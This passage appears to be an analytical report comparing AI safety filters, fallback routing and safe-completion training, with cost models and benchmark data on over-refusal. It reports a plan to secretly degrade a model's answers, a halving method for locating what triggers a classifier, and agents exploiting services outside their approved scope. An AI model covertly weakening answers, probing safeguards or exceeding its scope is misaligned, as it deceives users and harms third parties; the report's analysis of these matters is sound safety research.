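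This avoids much of the exclusion that vetting causes, but it suits only tasks with a fixed output. The findings are also dual-use, since a detailed description of a flaw can help someone exploit it. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code the customer owns, which reduces the permission problem but doesn't remove it.

### Training the model on its answers

OpenAI's safe-completion training extends output control to every conversation. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a replacement for training a model either to comply fully or to refuse.

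The problem appears in two prompts that ask for the same electrical specifications for remotely igniting a pyrotechnic charge. One reads like an engineering exercise, and OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full. The other begins by asking how to light the charge, and o3 refused it, offering no other help. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, so the wording determined whether it gave the specifications. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, declined to give specific values even for the innocent-sounding version. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a circuit template with the numbers left blank.

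The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a prompt and OpenAI's written policy for that subject, then chooses among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. A second model removes unsafe examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains on the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy.

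In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and receives a reward for each:

*r = h · s*

Here *s* measures safety, from 0 for a severe policy violation to 1 for full compliance, and *h* measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving clear reasons for declining and offering something useful instead. Under the older method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. The invented scores below for the pyrotechnics prompt show the difference.

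| Answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with standards and a blank template | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General answer with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The full specifications score zero, however helpful they are, and the bare refusal scores almost zero. The last row points to a possible weakness. Multiplying the scores allows extra helpfulness to outweigh a small violation, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy. How often this matters depends on how severely the safety grader marks borderline answers.

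OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. The test used to be whether the user wanted instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier. ChatGPT may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But if a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, ChatGPT should refuse to give even information that the policy otherwise allows.

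### What the tests found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair was two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Each model responded four times to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and another model graded the answers.

In the controlled comparison, the model with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3. The controlled comparison is better evidence for the training method, because the gain over o3 may come partly from GPT-5 being a stronger model.

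Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy supported the result on a separate sample of 2,000 prompts. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the controlled models were equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. When GPT-5 Thinking gave an unsafe answer, the grader rated the potential harm moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. A filter would have to block the whole answer to reduce harm by a similar amount.

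Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than a full point. Much of that gain may reflect politer and more informative refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. The prompts also came from ordinary traffic, so the results are weak evidence about skilled attackers.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a more recent test of how often models complete advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the usual screening and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the screening around that model. Nearly all the refusals therefore came from the model's own training, and vetting the user made almost no difference to these requests. This is strong evidence that trained behaviour can hold without a filter when people ask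 directly. The test doesn't measure whether the refusals were helpful, and OpenAI doesn't report any attempts to get round them.

Training can also keep a model within the limits of a job it has permission to do. This matters more as agents work unsupervised, because checking the user's identity doesn't stop an agent from attacking the wrong computer. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's results from tests in which a model had the chance to exploit services outside the approved scope. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of tests, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to The Vanguard USA, the training included a simulation based on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

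### Harder to inspect and slower to change

An operator can log a separate classifier's scores, move its threshold, or test a new version in a shadow deployment. Safe-completion training also uses a safety score, but only while the model is learning. Afterwards, the judgement is part of how the model writes, and the operator has no threshold to adjust. Reviewers can examine the model's written reasoning, as with the pyrotechnics prompts, but reading it takes much longer than comparing scores. Users also have trouble seeing what the model judged if it answers in general terms without mentioning what it left out.

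Classifiers also have the advantage of being quick to repair. Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique in less than three weeks in June 2026, and it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch. Quick fixes like these matter to customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

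OpenAI had a harder time loosening trained behaviour. It released GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026 mainly to reduce refusals, but researchers still ran into persistent refusals, and the model completed only 57.3% of the advanced security requests. After further training, GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% in August. OpenAI also spent those three months on a stronger underlying model and new hacking skills, so changing refusals alone would have taken less time. Even so, OpenAI needed another model to reduce the refusals, and it then had to test that model and keep it away from the general public.

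Researchers are working on steering, which adjusts a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it writes, without retraining it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a steering method meant to turn refusals into explanations with constructive alternatives, without changing the decision to refuse. This could make refusals more useful, but it wouldn't help a security researcher whose legitimate request the model still refuses.

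### How current systems combine the methods

OpenAI and Anthropic both use identity to decide how much screening a user gets, and OpenAI also uses it to decide which model the user can access. Suppose the developer who asked for vulnerabilities in a file now wants an exploit for one of them. If the developer has no approval, the classifiers may block the request. If they miss it, GPT-5.6 Sol should still decline and offer safer help, because of its training. Daybreak Blue removes the classifier block, but the model may still refuse. In that case, the developer's employer can apply for Daybreak Red, which gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model OpenAI has trained to help with such work.

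Anthropic, by contrast, could create Mythos 5 by changing the classifiers around Fable 5. This is simpler than training a second model, but it makes the classifiers more important, because a user who gets past them can use the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations.

Approved users remain under supervision. Anthropic warns them that its classifiers may still block permitted work by mistake. OpenAI monitors how they use its models and encourages those who use Codex to switch on automatic review, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before the agent runs them. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also made the model check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

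## What mistakes cost under each design

A filter and a router that share a detector make the same mistakes, but with different consequences. Choosing between them means weighing how much the router's fallback helps many honest people against how much it helps a few dishonest ones.

### When routing beats refusal

The following calculation is original to this report and uses invented numbers. Suppose a flagged request is harmful with probability *p*. If it is harmless, a full answer from the strong model is worth *V* to the user, and the fallback model's answer keeps a share *q* of that value. If it is harmful, the strong model's answer does harm *H*, and the fallback's does harm *h*. *H* and *h* count only harm that the attacker could not have done with other tools.

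| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | *pH* |
| Route | *ph* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*V* |
| Block | (1 − *p*)*V* |

Setting two of these costs equal gives the odds of harm, *p*/(1 − *p*), at which the provider should switch from one choice to the other. Without a router, it should start blocking at odds of *V*/*H*. With a router, it should start routing at (1 − *q*)*V*/(*H* − *h*) and start blocking at *qV*/*h*. Routing is the cheapest choice only between those two points, so the first has to be lower than the second:

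(1 − *q*)*V*/(*H* − *h*) < *qV*/*h*

Multiplying out gives *h* − *qh* < *qH* − *qh*, which simplifies to *h* < *qH*. The fallback has to keep a larger share of the value than of the harm. If *q* is 0.8, the provider could keep the same 80% of the value without a fallback by letting the strong model answer a random 80% of flagged requests and refusing the rest. That would let through 80% of the harm, so the fallback is worth running only if it lets through less.

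Suppose *V* = 1, *H* = 1,000, *h* = 50 and *q* = 0.8. One harmful answer from the strong model then does as much damage as losing 1,000 good answers, and one from the fallback does a twentieth of that damage. A filter alone should block a request once the odds that it is harmful reach 1 to 1,000. If a router is also available, the system should start routing requests at odds of 1 to 4,750 and blocking them at 1 to 62.5.

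| Chance that the request is harmful | Cost of allowing | Cost of routing | Cost of blocking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Allow |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.00 | Route |
| 1 in 200 | 5.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | Route |
| 1 in 20 | 50.00 | 2.69 | 0.95 | Block |

Routing leaves some honest users worse off, as the second row shows. At a risk of 1 in 2,000, a provider with only a filter would let the strong model answer, but one with a router would send the request to a weaker model. Because routing a request does less harm than blocking it, intervening is worthwhile in more cases. That fits Anthropic's decision to give Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than its earlier models.

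The last row shows that a router doesn't replace a filter. The policy whose mistakes do the least harm allows the safest requests, routes the middle group and blocks the most suspicious. Anthropic does something similar on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, where some flagged requests fall back and others are blocked outright, although it divides them mainly by subject. It is also working on using signals of how trustworthy an account is, which would amount to adjusting *p*.

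People who worry about biological weapons would put *H* far above 1,000. If *H* and *h* both rise a thousandfold, *h* is still below *qH*, but routing begins at odds of 1 to 4.75 million and blocking replaces it at 1 to 62,500. A provider that accepts those values should refuse almost anything suspicious, even though its fallback is one-twentieth as dangerous as its best model.

The formula also assumes that refusing a risky request does no harm. But an error message could hurt a person in distress, so these numbers don't apply to ChatGPT's safety router.

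### The reject option and learning to defer

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a similar three-way choice for machines that read printed characters, in papers from 1957 and 1970. A machine that can't distinguish a 3 from an 8 may reject the character and leave it to a person. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *d* for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever the probability that its best guess is right is below 1 − *d*. With only two possible characters, that probability is at least one half, so rejecting is useful only if *d* is less than one half.

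The condition for routing has the same form. Dividing *h* < *qH* by *H* and rearranging gives *h*/*H* + (1 − *q*) < 1, so the share of harm that remains plus the share of value lost must be less than one. In Chow's problem both shares equal *d*.

Chow assigned every rejection the same penalty, but a fallback model handles some requests much better than others, and handing over a request achieves nothing if both models would get it wrong. Research on learning to defer takes this into account. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained a classifier to hand cases to an outside decision-maker based partly on how well that decision-maker would do on them.

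For a provider, this means training the router on both how risky requests look and how the fallback handles the flagged ones. Anthropic's separate fallbacks for biology and hacking are a coarse version of this, with one judgment per subject. The comparison is limited because people usually defer to someone more capable, whereas a provider wants its fallback to do well on harmless requests and badly on harmful ones, which may require the same skill.

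### A million requests

The chance *p* depends on both the detector and how common harmful requests are. If 0.1% of a million requests are harmful, a detector with 95% sensitivity catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones. With a 2% false positive rate, it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 22 is harmful.

With the values above, refusing the flagged requests causes a smaller total loss than routing them, even though nearly all of them are innocent. Refusal causes a loss of 19,980 in missing answers. Routing causes a loss of only 3,996 in quality, but the fallback's answers to the 950 attackers add 47,500 in harm, which brings the total to 51,496.

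The result reverses if only 0.01% of requests are harmful. The same detector then flags 95 attackers and about 20,000 honest users, and mistakes cost about 8,750 under routing and about 20,000 under refusal. With this detector, routing flagged requests is best if between about one in 226,000 and one in 3,000 requests is harmful. If harmful requests are rarer than that, the provider should let even flagged requests through. At the original rate of one in 1,000, routing is best only if *h* is below about 17.

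The 50 harmful requests that the detector misses cost 50,000 under both designs, more than twice the cost of refusing every flagged request. A provider with this detector might gain more from catching a few more harmful requests than from changing how it handles the requests it flags.

### Setting the threshold

A provider can lower its threshold to catch more attackers if it accepts more false positives. Šléher and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for routing by topic. Their benchmark contains 9,000 test questions on law, finance and health, which a router should send to the right specialist, and 13,457 texts from seven other collections, which it should reject. They kept those seven collections out of the training data because real users send requests nobody anticipated.

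The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the two groups, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either accuracy is low. A small Llama model rejected 99.8% of the unwanted texts but sent only 26.4% of the legitimate questions to the right specialist, so it scored 41.7%.

Raising the confidence threshold makes WideMLP, the benchmark's fast text classifier, stricter, because its score measures how well a question fits a permitted topic.

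| Confidence threshold | Legitimate questions sent to the right place | Unwanted texts rejected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| 0.90 | 90.9% | 80.4% | 85.3% |
| 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7% |

The 0.99 threshold has the better overall score, but a provider can't choose a threshold from a single accuracy score, because the better choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that one query in 1,000 is unwanted and that letting it through is as bad as losing 1,000 good answers. Per thousand queries, the mistakes at the 0.99 threshold are then as bad as losing about 242 good answers, compared with about 330 at 0.75. If letting an unwanted query through is only as bad as losing 100 good answers, the totals are about 164 and 90, and the looser 0.75 threshold is better.

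Speed also limits the choice of detector. The fastest classifier, fastText, took less than a tenth of a millisecond per query and scored 80.1%. Language models are much slower. GPT-4o-mini took 667 milliseconds per query, or 39 in batches of 256, but a chat service can't always wait for a full batch.

Llama Guard rejected none of the off-topic questions about machine learning. This counts against it in the benchmark but is the right result for a safety model, since those questions are harmless. The larger version caught 93% of the texts in one hate speech collection. The accuracies printed for both versions on legitimate questions are identical to their averages on unwanted texts, which suggests a copying error.

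All these scores measure whether the router picks the right destination. They don't cover what the destination model writes, so they give no estimate of *h* or *q*.

### False positives on Fable 5

The best-known figure for Fable 5 is that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. Anthropic counted every session in which the safeguards triggered, correctly or not, so this is not a false positive rate. Independent tests show more clearly who was affected, at least in biology and medicine.

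Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5 on questions from eight collections in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. Fable 5 refused a substantial share of the questions in six collections, while the older models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% on the text tests. The table also gives the accuracy of Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback at launch.

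| Test | Fable 5's refusals | Fable 5's accuracy when it answered | Opus 4.8's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 8.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| PathVQA (tissue images) | 41.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
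| RareBench (rare diseases, first diagnosis correct) | 99.4% | Too few answers | 27.4% |

On MedQA, 92% of the refused questions came from the part of the exam on basic science, such as anatomy and pharmacology. RareBench asks for ten possible diagnoses from a list of symptoms. Refusals there were most common for inherited metabolic disorders such as phenylketonuria, even though a list of a sick child's symptoms bears little resemblance to a weapons project. Refusals were not entirely consistent, as Fable 5 answered two of three Marfan syndrome cases in the same part of the collection and refused the other.

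Rewording the prompt didn't help much. The original RareBench prompt described the model as a clinical decision support system. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed that line and asked again, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the questions it had refused before.

Developers have to switch on fallback in the API, which may explain why no refused question went to Opus 4.8, a result that puzzled Okonkwo and colleagues. They ran each question once, and their paper appeared in July, before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Their percentages also come from exam collections that contain a lot of biology. In Artificial Analysis's broader index (2026), only about 8% of tasks had a fallback, and most of those were science questions.

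The narrower classifier did not solve the problem for professionals. LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, had Fable 5.1 attempt biology tasks 10,552 times on its release day in September. The model refused all of the long tasks and nearly all of the tasks on therapeutics and biosecurity. In one collection, it answered 7 of 100 tasks. It refused some tasks on obviously dual-use subjects, such as how viruses escape immunity, but also some on how a patient's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused questions about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

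Anthropic started charging for biology refusals that same month, citing a low false positive rate. Both findings can be true because "false positive" has two meanings. Anthropic defines it as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope. Drug design is inside that scope, so by this definition a classifier that stops a cancer researcher has worked correctly. In the cost calculation, she is a harmless user who loses part of her answer. A provider can therefore reduce its false positive rate to nearly zero while harmless users still bear most of the losses.

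### How much value the fallback keeps

The same tests give rough estimates of *q*. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many questions on biology and cybersecurity (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% with the fallback's answers and 55.56% when every refusal counts as a failure.

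Those two scores put a lower limit on how well Opus 4.8 did. Fable 5 refused at most 44.44% of the questions, because it answered the rest correctly. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.62% of all the questions, so it got at least about 85% of the refused ones right. Even if Fable 5 would have answered all the refused questions correctly, *q* was at least about 0.85.

The estimate for programming is lower and much less certain. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 involved a fallback. Counting all 23 as failures reduces the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, a difference of 16 tasks, so 16 of the 23 (70%) succeeded, compared with 86% of the other tasks. That puts *q* at about 0.8, but with so few tasks the fallback's true success rate could plausibly be from 49% to 84%. The flagged tasks may also have been harder or easier than the rest.

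In the medical tests, Opus 4.8's accuracy ranged from 74% to 98% of Fable 5's, although Fable 5's scores cover only the questions it agreed to answer. The fallback keeps most of the value on standard exam material but less on specialist questions. On MedQA, at least 179 of the 222 questions that Fable 5 refused were answered correctly by all three other models.

Exam scores probably overstate *q* for professionals, because an exam counts a wrong answer as zero. In one of LatchBio's tasks, several software tools gave different counts of deletions in a genome. Fable 5.1 kept only the deletions at least two tools had found, while Opus 5 added together everything any tool had found and got far too many. A researcher who relies on Opus 5's count may be worse off than one who gets a refusal and goes to a colleague. Where that is true, *q* is negative and routing isn't worthwhile, however safe the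 fallback is.

### How much harm the fallback does

There is much less evidence about *h*, since Anthropic's launch tests of the cybersecurity classifiers left out the fallback's answers.

The dispute over the Amazon report in June offers indirect evidence about *h* and *H*. If Anthropic was right that Opus 4.8 could reproduce what the researchers had got from Fable 5, the two values were about equal for those requests, and routing can't be the choice that minimizes losses. Since other companies' models could do the same work, both values were probably close to zero, and Anthropic should have allowed the requests. If the work was dangerous despite being widely available, Anthropic should have blocked them. Sending them to Opus 4.8 makes sense only as part of a safety margin.

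A fallback model's own refusals reduce both *h* and *q*. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Opus 4.8 declined to examine 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of benign ones. Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of benign ones, and Haiku 4.5 declined none.

If Opus 4.8 declined flagged requests at those rates, *h* in the worked example would fall from 50 to about 12, and *q* would fall from 0.8 to about 0.75. Routing the flagged requests from the original million would then cost about 16,300, compared with 19,980 for refusing them. With Sonnet 5's rates, the saving would be half as large, because Sonnet 5 turns away more than a third of the honest users. The best fallback is therefore a model that refuses harmful requests but few honest ones, which a weaker model won't necessarily do.

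These rates may not apply to people who ask for help with a weapon, and they don't measure what happens after the first refusal. When Opus 4.8 did examine a toxin, it identified the toxin as hazardous only 28% of the time, so an attacker who gets the model to engage might meet little further resistance.

### How each design fails

| What goes wrong | With a filter | With a router |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a harmful request | The strong model answers | The strong model answers |
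| The detector flags a harmless request | The user gets no answer | The user gets a weaker answer |
| The fallback helps an attacker | Not possible | Harm *h* |
| A flag interrupts a long task | The work stops | The fallback continues with less context |
| The flagged text stays in the conversation | Refusals can continue until the user removes it | Later harmless turns also go to the fallback |
| The fallback is overloaded | Not possible | The user gets a refusal |

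Routers can also be manipulated into choosing the wrong destination.

The loss of context matters most for agents. In LatchBio's tests outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median such run, the model had already produced about 1,900 tokens and carried out four commands. A filter wastes that work, so LatchBio recommends switching on a fallback. But when a flag interrupts a streamed answer, Anthropic passes the fallback only the text written so far. The API removes Fable 5.1's reasoning because other generally available models can't read it. The fallback may therefore repeat a mistake that Fable 5.1 had already corrected in its reasoning.

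Routing can be worse for an honest user than refusal if the conversation stays on the fallback. With *q* at 0.8, the user loses 0.2 on each weaker answer and 1 on a refusal, so five turns on the fallback lose as much as one refusal. In the API, the switch lasts for about an hour, which is long enough for many more than five turns. This comparison assumes that the refused user can remove the offending message and carry on with the strong model. If every later turn would trigger another refusal, staying on the fallback is better. The loss from routing is also smaller when the later turns are easy, because a weaker model handles those nearly as well.

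The fallback is most likely to be overloaded when flags suddenly increase, for example after an update makes the classifier too sensitive. The router then starts refusing flagged users just when an unusually large share of them are innocent. Developers who plan fallback capacity for a normal day won't have enough for such a surge.

Both designs can also penalise users for text they didn't write. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message before retrying, but that can't help if the problem is in a data file. In LatchBio's tests, 40% of the refusals during an analysis involved opening a file in a common format for single-cell data.

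Even the software around the model can affect how often it refuses. On one set of tasks, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. With Opus 5, Claude Code had produced more refusals than Pi on everything except biosecurity, so neither program consistently produces fewer refusals. A flag that depends on the choice of program is weak evidence about the user, and a provider that treats it as strong evidence will overestimate *p*.

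### Measurements that would settle the comparison

Anthropic is in a good position to measure *q*, because Mythos 5.1 is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. It could take a random sample of flagged requests that reviewers consider harmless and have both Mythos 5.1 and the fallback answer each one. Specialists would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and would rate a convincing wrong answer as worse than no answer. Anthropic would need separate results for each field, because an average over students and drug designers would not accurately describe either group.

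To estimate *h*, a provider would have to test people as well as models. Participants could attempt safe stand-ins for harmful tasks in three groups: one with the strong model and no safeguards, one with the fallback and its usual safeguards, and one with only the tools anyone can already get. Subtracting the third group's results from those of the other two would give *H* and *h*, respectively. The fallback should start from the half-finished answers it receives in the real product, because those may contain the strong model's best ideas.

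The detector's misses are harder to count. In the example of a million requests, a reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 unflagged requests to find a harmful one, so providers need to plant test attacks in the traffic. Providers can much more easily record how many fallback attempts end in a refusal, how many harmless turns in a conversation go to the weaker model, and what people do after a refusal. If most people who are refused get the same help from another company within a minute, honest users lose less than *V* from a refusal, and the refusal prevents less harm than *H*.

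A rough estimate of *H* would be enough for many of these decisions. *H* helps determine when a provider should stop allowing requests, but blocking becomes better than routing at *qV*/*h*, which doesn't depend on *H*. Once a request is suspicious enough to need some intervention, the provider needs to know how dangerous its fallback is and can ignore the strong model's danger.

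## Whether users should be told that a request was rerouted

A weaker answer does less damage when the user knows it is weaker, so a provider can make a fallback more useful by labelling it. A developer who asks a model to check a file for vulnerabilities may release the code if they think the newest model found nothing, but if they know an older model did the review, they can run another scanner first.

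Disclosure is mainly an issue for routing, because users can see when a filter returns an error or a refusal but may not notice that an answer came from a substitute model. Hidden routing means sending a request elsewhere, or weakening the answer, without telling the user when it happens. OpenAI and Anthropic each faced a dispute over hidden routing after announcing that some answers might be affected without saying which ones.

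### ChatGPT users find another model in their chats

On 27 September 2025, a user posted on X that ChatGPT was passing messages to a model OpenAI had never documented. OpenAI had announced its plan to reroute distressed users on 2 September, but The Decoder reported that the app didn't notify users when it switched models.

A day later, Lex published an analysis of 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, using the technical data that came with each answer. One field showed that an "auto-switcher" was on, another that it had overridden the usual choice of model, and a third gave the responding model as "gpt-5-chat-safety". Two of the prompts asked for the same thing. ChatGPT answered "Distil that last reply for me" with the selected model, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. (Nexus was Lex's name for the chatbot's persona.)

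The data fields are good evidence that ChatGPT switched models without showing it, but much weaker evidence of what triggered the switch. The second prompt added both praise and a name, so comparing the two prompts can't show which of them mattered. Lex also used a language model to parse the data. And one person's chats with a persona don't show how often the router affected anyone else.

In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI's Nick Turley wrote that ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked". This helps only users who already suspect a switch. Because the router worked message by message, a user who wanted to be sure would have had to ask after every answer. The question is also a new message, and Turley did not say whether the reply would name the model answering it or the one that wrote the previous answer. He gave no reason in the post for leaving out an automatic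 notice.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic had a reason for hiding its safeguard. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it described the plan on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Willison (2026) quoted the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building systems to prepare training data, infrastructure for training across many machines, or specialised AI chips.

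For cybersecurity, biology and distillation, users would see a fallback to another model. For AI development, Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would keep answering. The safeguards would make its answers less effective through methods such as modifying the prompt, steering the model's activations, or fine-tuning a small number of its weights.

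Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In a passage quoted by thezvi, it added that Claude would "still respond helpfully". The user would have received a fluent answer that had deliberately been made worse.

A fallback to Opus 4.8 at least gives the user a model that other people have used and tested, whereas nobody outside Anthropic had tested the weakened Fable 5. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, along with apparent distress in the model. According to the card, the launched version did not increase this distress. The card doesn't report how much worse the answers became.

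Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". He wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge is "categorically misaligned", and he worried that a company could next use a model to secretly manipulate a workplace it considered unsafe. Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy adviser, called the plan "secret sabotage". Goldman reported that Ball told followers it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Claude would become "a bit dumb" whenever research on Alzheimer's disease involved AI.

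Some of the criticism was of the restriction itself, so notifying users would not have answered it. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that a company worried about the pace of AI should stop using its own best model for AI research and let everyone else use it. By contrast, thezvi considered the restriction legitimate but thought concealing it was a serious mistake.

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the apology in its statement to Wired: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic promised to make the fallback visible and to have the API return a reason for each refusal, but warned that users might see more false positives as a result. It revised the system card on 11 June and listed the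 changes at the front.

Lambert praised the quick reversal but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Anthropic had shown that it was willing to weaken answers secretly, and customers have no easy way to check that it has stopped.

### Would secrecy have worked?

In the posts announcing the reversal, Anthropic defended its original choice as a way to save time. It said that making a visible safeguard robust against probing would have delayed the release, while a hidden one could be narrow from the start.

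A calculation with invented numbers shows how much secrecy might slow down a competitor. Suppose one line in a 1,000-line request triggers the classifier. With a visible notice, the competitor can find the line in about ten attempts by sending half the lines, checking for the notice, and repeatedly halving the part that triggers it. If the weakening is hidden, the competitor has to judge by the quality of the answers. Suppose the full model solves a test problem 60% of the time and the weakened one 40%. The competitor then needs about 47 tries at each step to have an 80% chance of noticing the weakening and a 5% chance of a false alarm, or about 470 tries in total.

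That is an obstacle, but a large AI company can afford 470 requests and employs people who recognise bad advice about training models. The company also knew from the system card what to look for. An academic whose experiment keeps failing is unlikely to ask the same question 47 times to find out whether Claude is holding back. Secrecy would therefore have misled honest researchers for longer than the competitors it was meant to stop.

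Anthropic also chose visible fallbacks for biology, where it feared mass-casualty weapons, and for hacking, where it feared large-scale attacks. It said it was uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development were. If probing made visible safeguards unworkable, secrecy would have been most valuable in biology.

Anthropic could reply that the biology classifier was robust because it had a wide safety margin. An equally wide margin for AI development would have interrupted the ordinary machine learning work that many of Anthropic's customers do. On this view, the company could choose a broad visible safeguard, a narrow hidden one, or a later release.

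Later events weaken that defence. Anthropic narrowed its visible biology classifier within two months and kept the notice when it responded to the Amazon report. The visible safeguard for AI development now covers what Anthropic calls a narrow set of tasks, and its false positive rate is among the company's lowest. Charging for refusals also discourages probing without deceiving anyone.

Anthropic therefore seems to have taken about three months to build a safeguard that was visible and narrow. Anthropic measured the false positive rates itself, and they don't show how many competitors get past the classifier. Secrecy might have offered some protection during those months, but Anthropic could also have used a broader visible fallback or released Fable 5 later.

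### Benchmark scores from two models

Even visible fallbacks caused trouble for people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. To measure what Fable 5 could do, evaluators had to search the logs and separate out the tasks Opus 4.8 had worked on.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported results for switched tasks separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that switched to Opus 4.8, often after Fable 5 had started, and the combined score was 22.0%. These figures don't quite fit the report that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, since that share would give a combined score of about 21%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and switched tasks differently.

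An overall average can hide how much refusals affect results on a single benchmark. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, its main index score for Fable 5 fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but Fable 5's rank on GPQA Diamond fell from second to 94th.

Anthropic's own results for Fable 5 also include work by Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Anthropic discloses that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and finished on Opus 4.8. Without that disclosure, a reader would probably take 84.3% as a measure of Fable 5 alone.

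Under the hidden safeguard, evaluators would have had no log entry to search for. If Fable 5 had scored badly on a test of designing AI chips, nobody outside Anthropic could have known whether it lacked the skill or the safeguard had limited it. A study that used Fable 5 to compare methods of training AI models could have reached the wrong conclusion for the same reason.

The UK AI Security Institute has since added support for fallbacks to Inspect, its software for testing models. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records the model the evaluator requested, the model that answered and the number of requests the fallback handled. It marks where in the conversation the switch happened and counts the fallbacks for each test item, so the evaluator can filter out items that a second model worked on. It also records later turns that go straight to the fallback.

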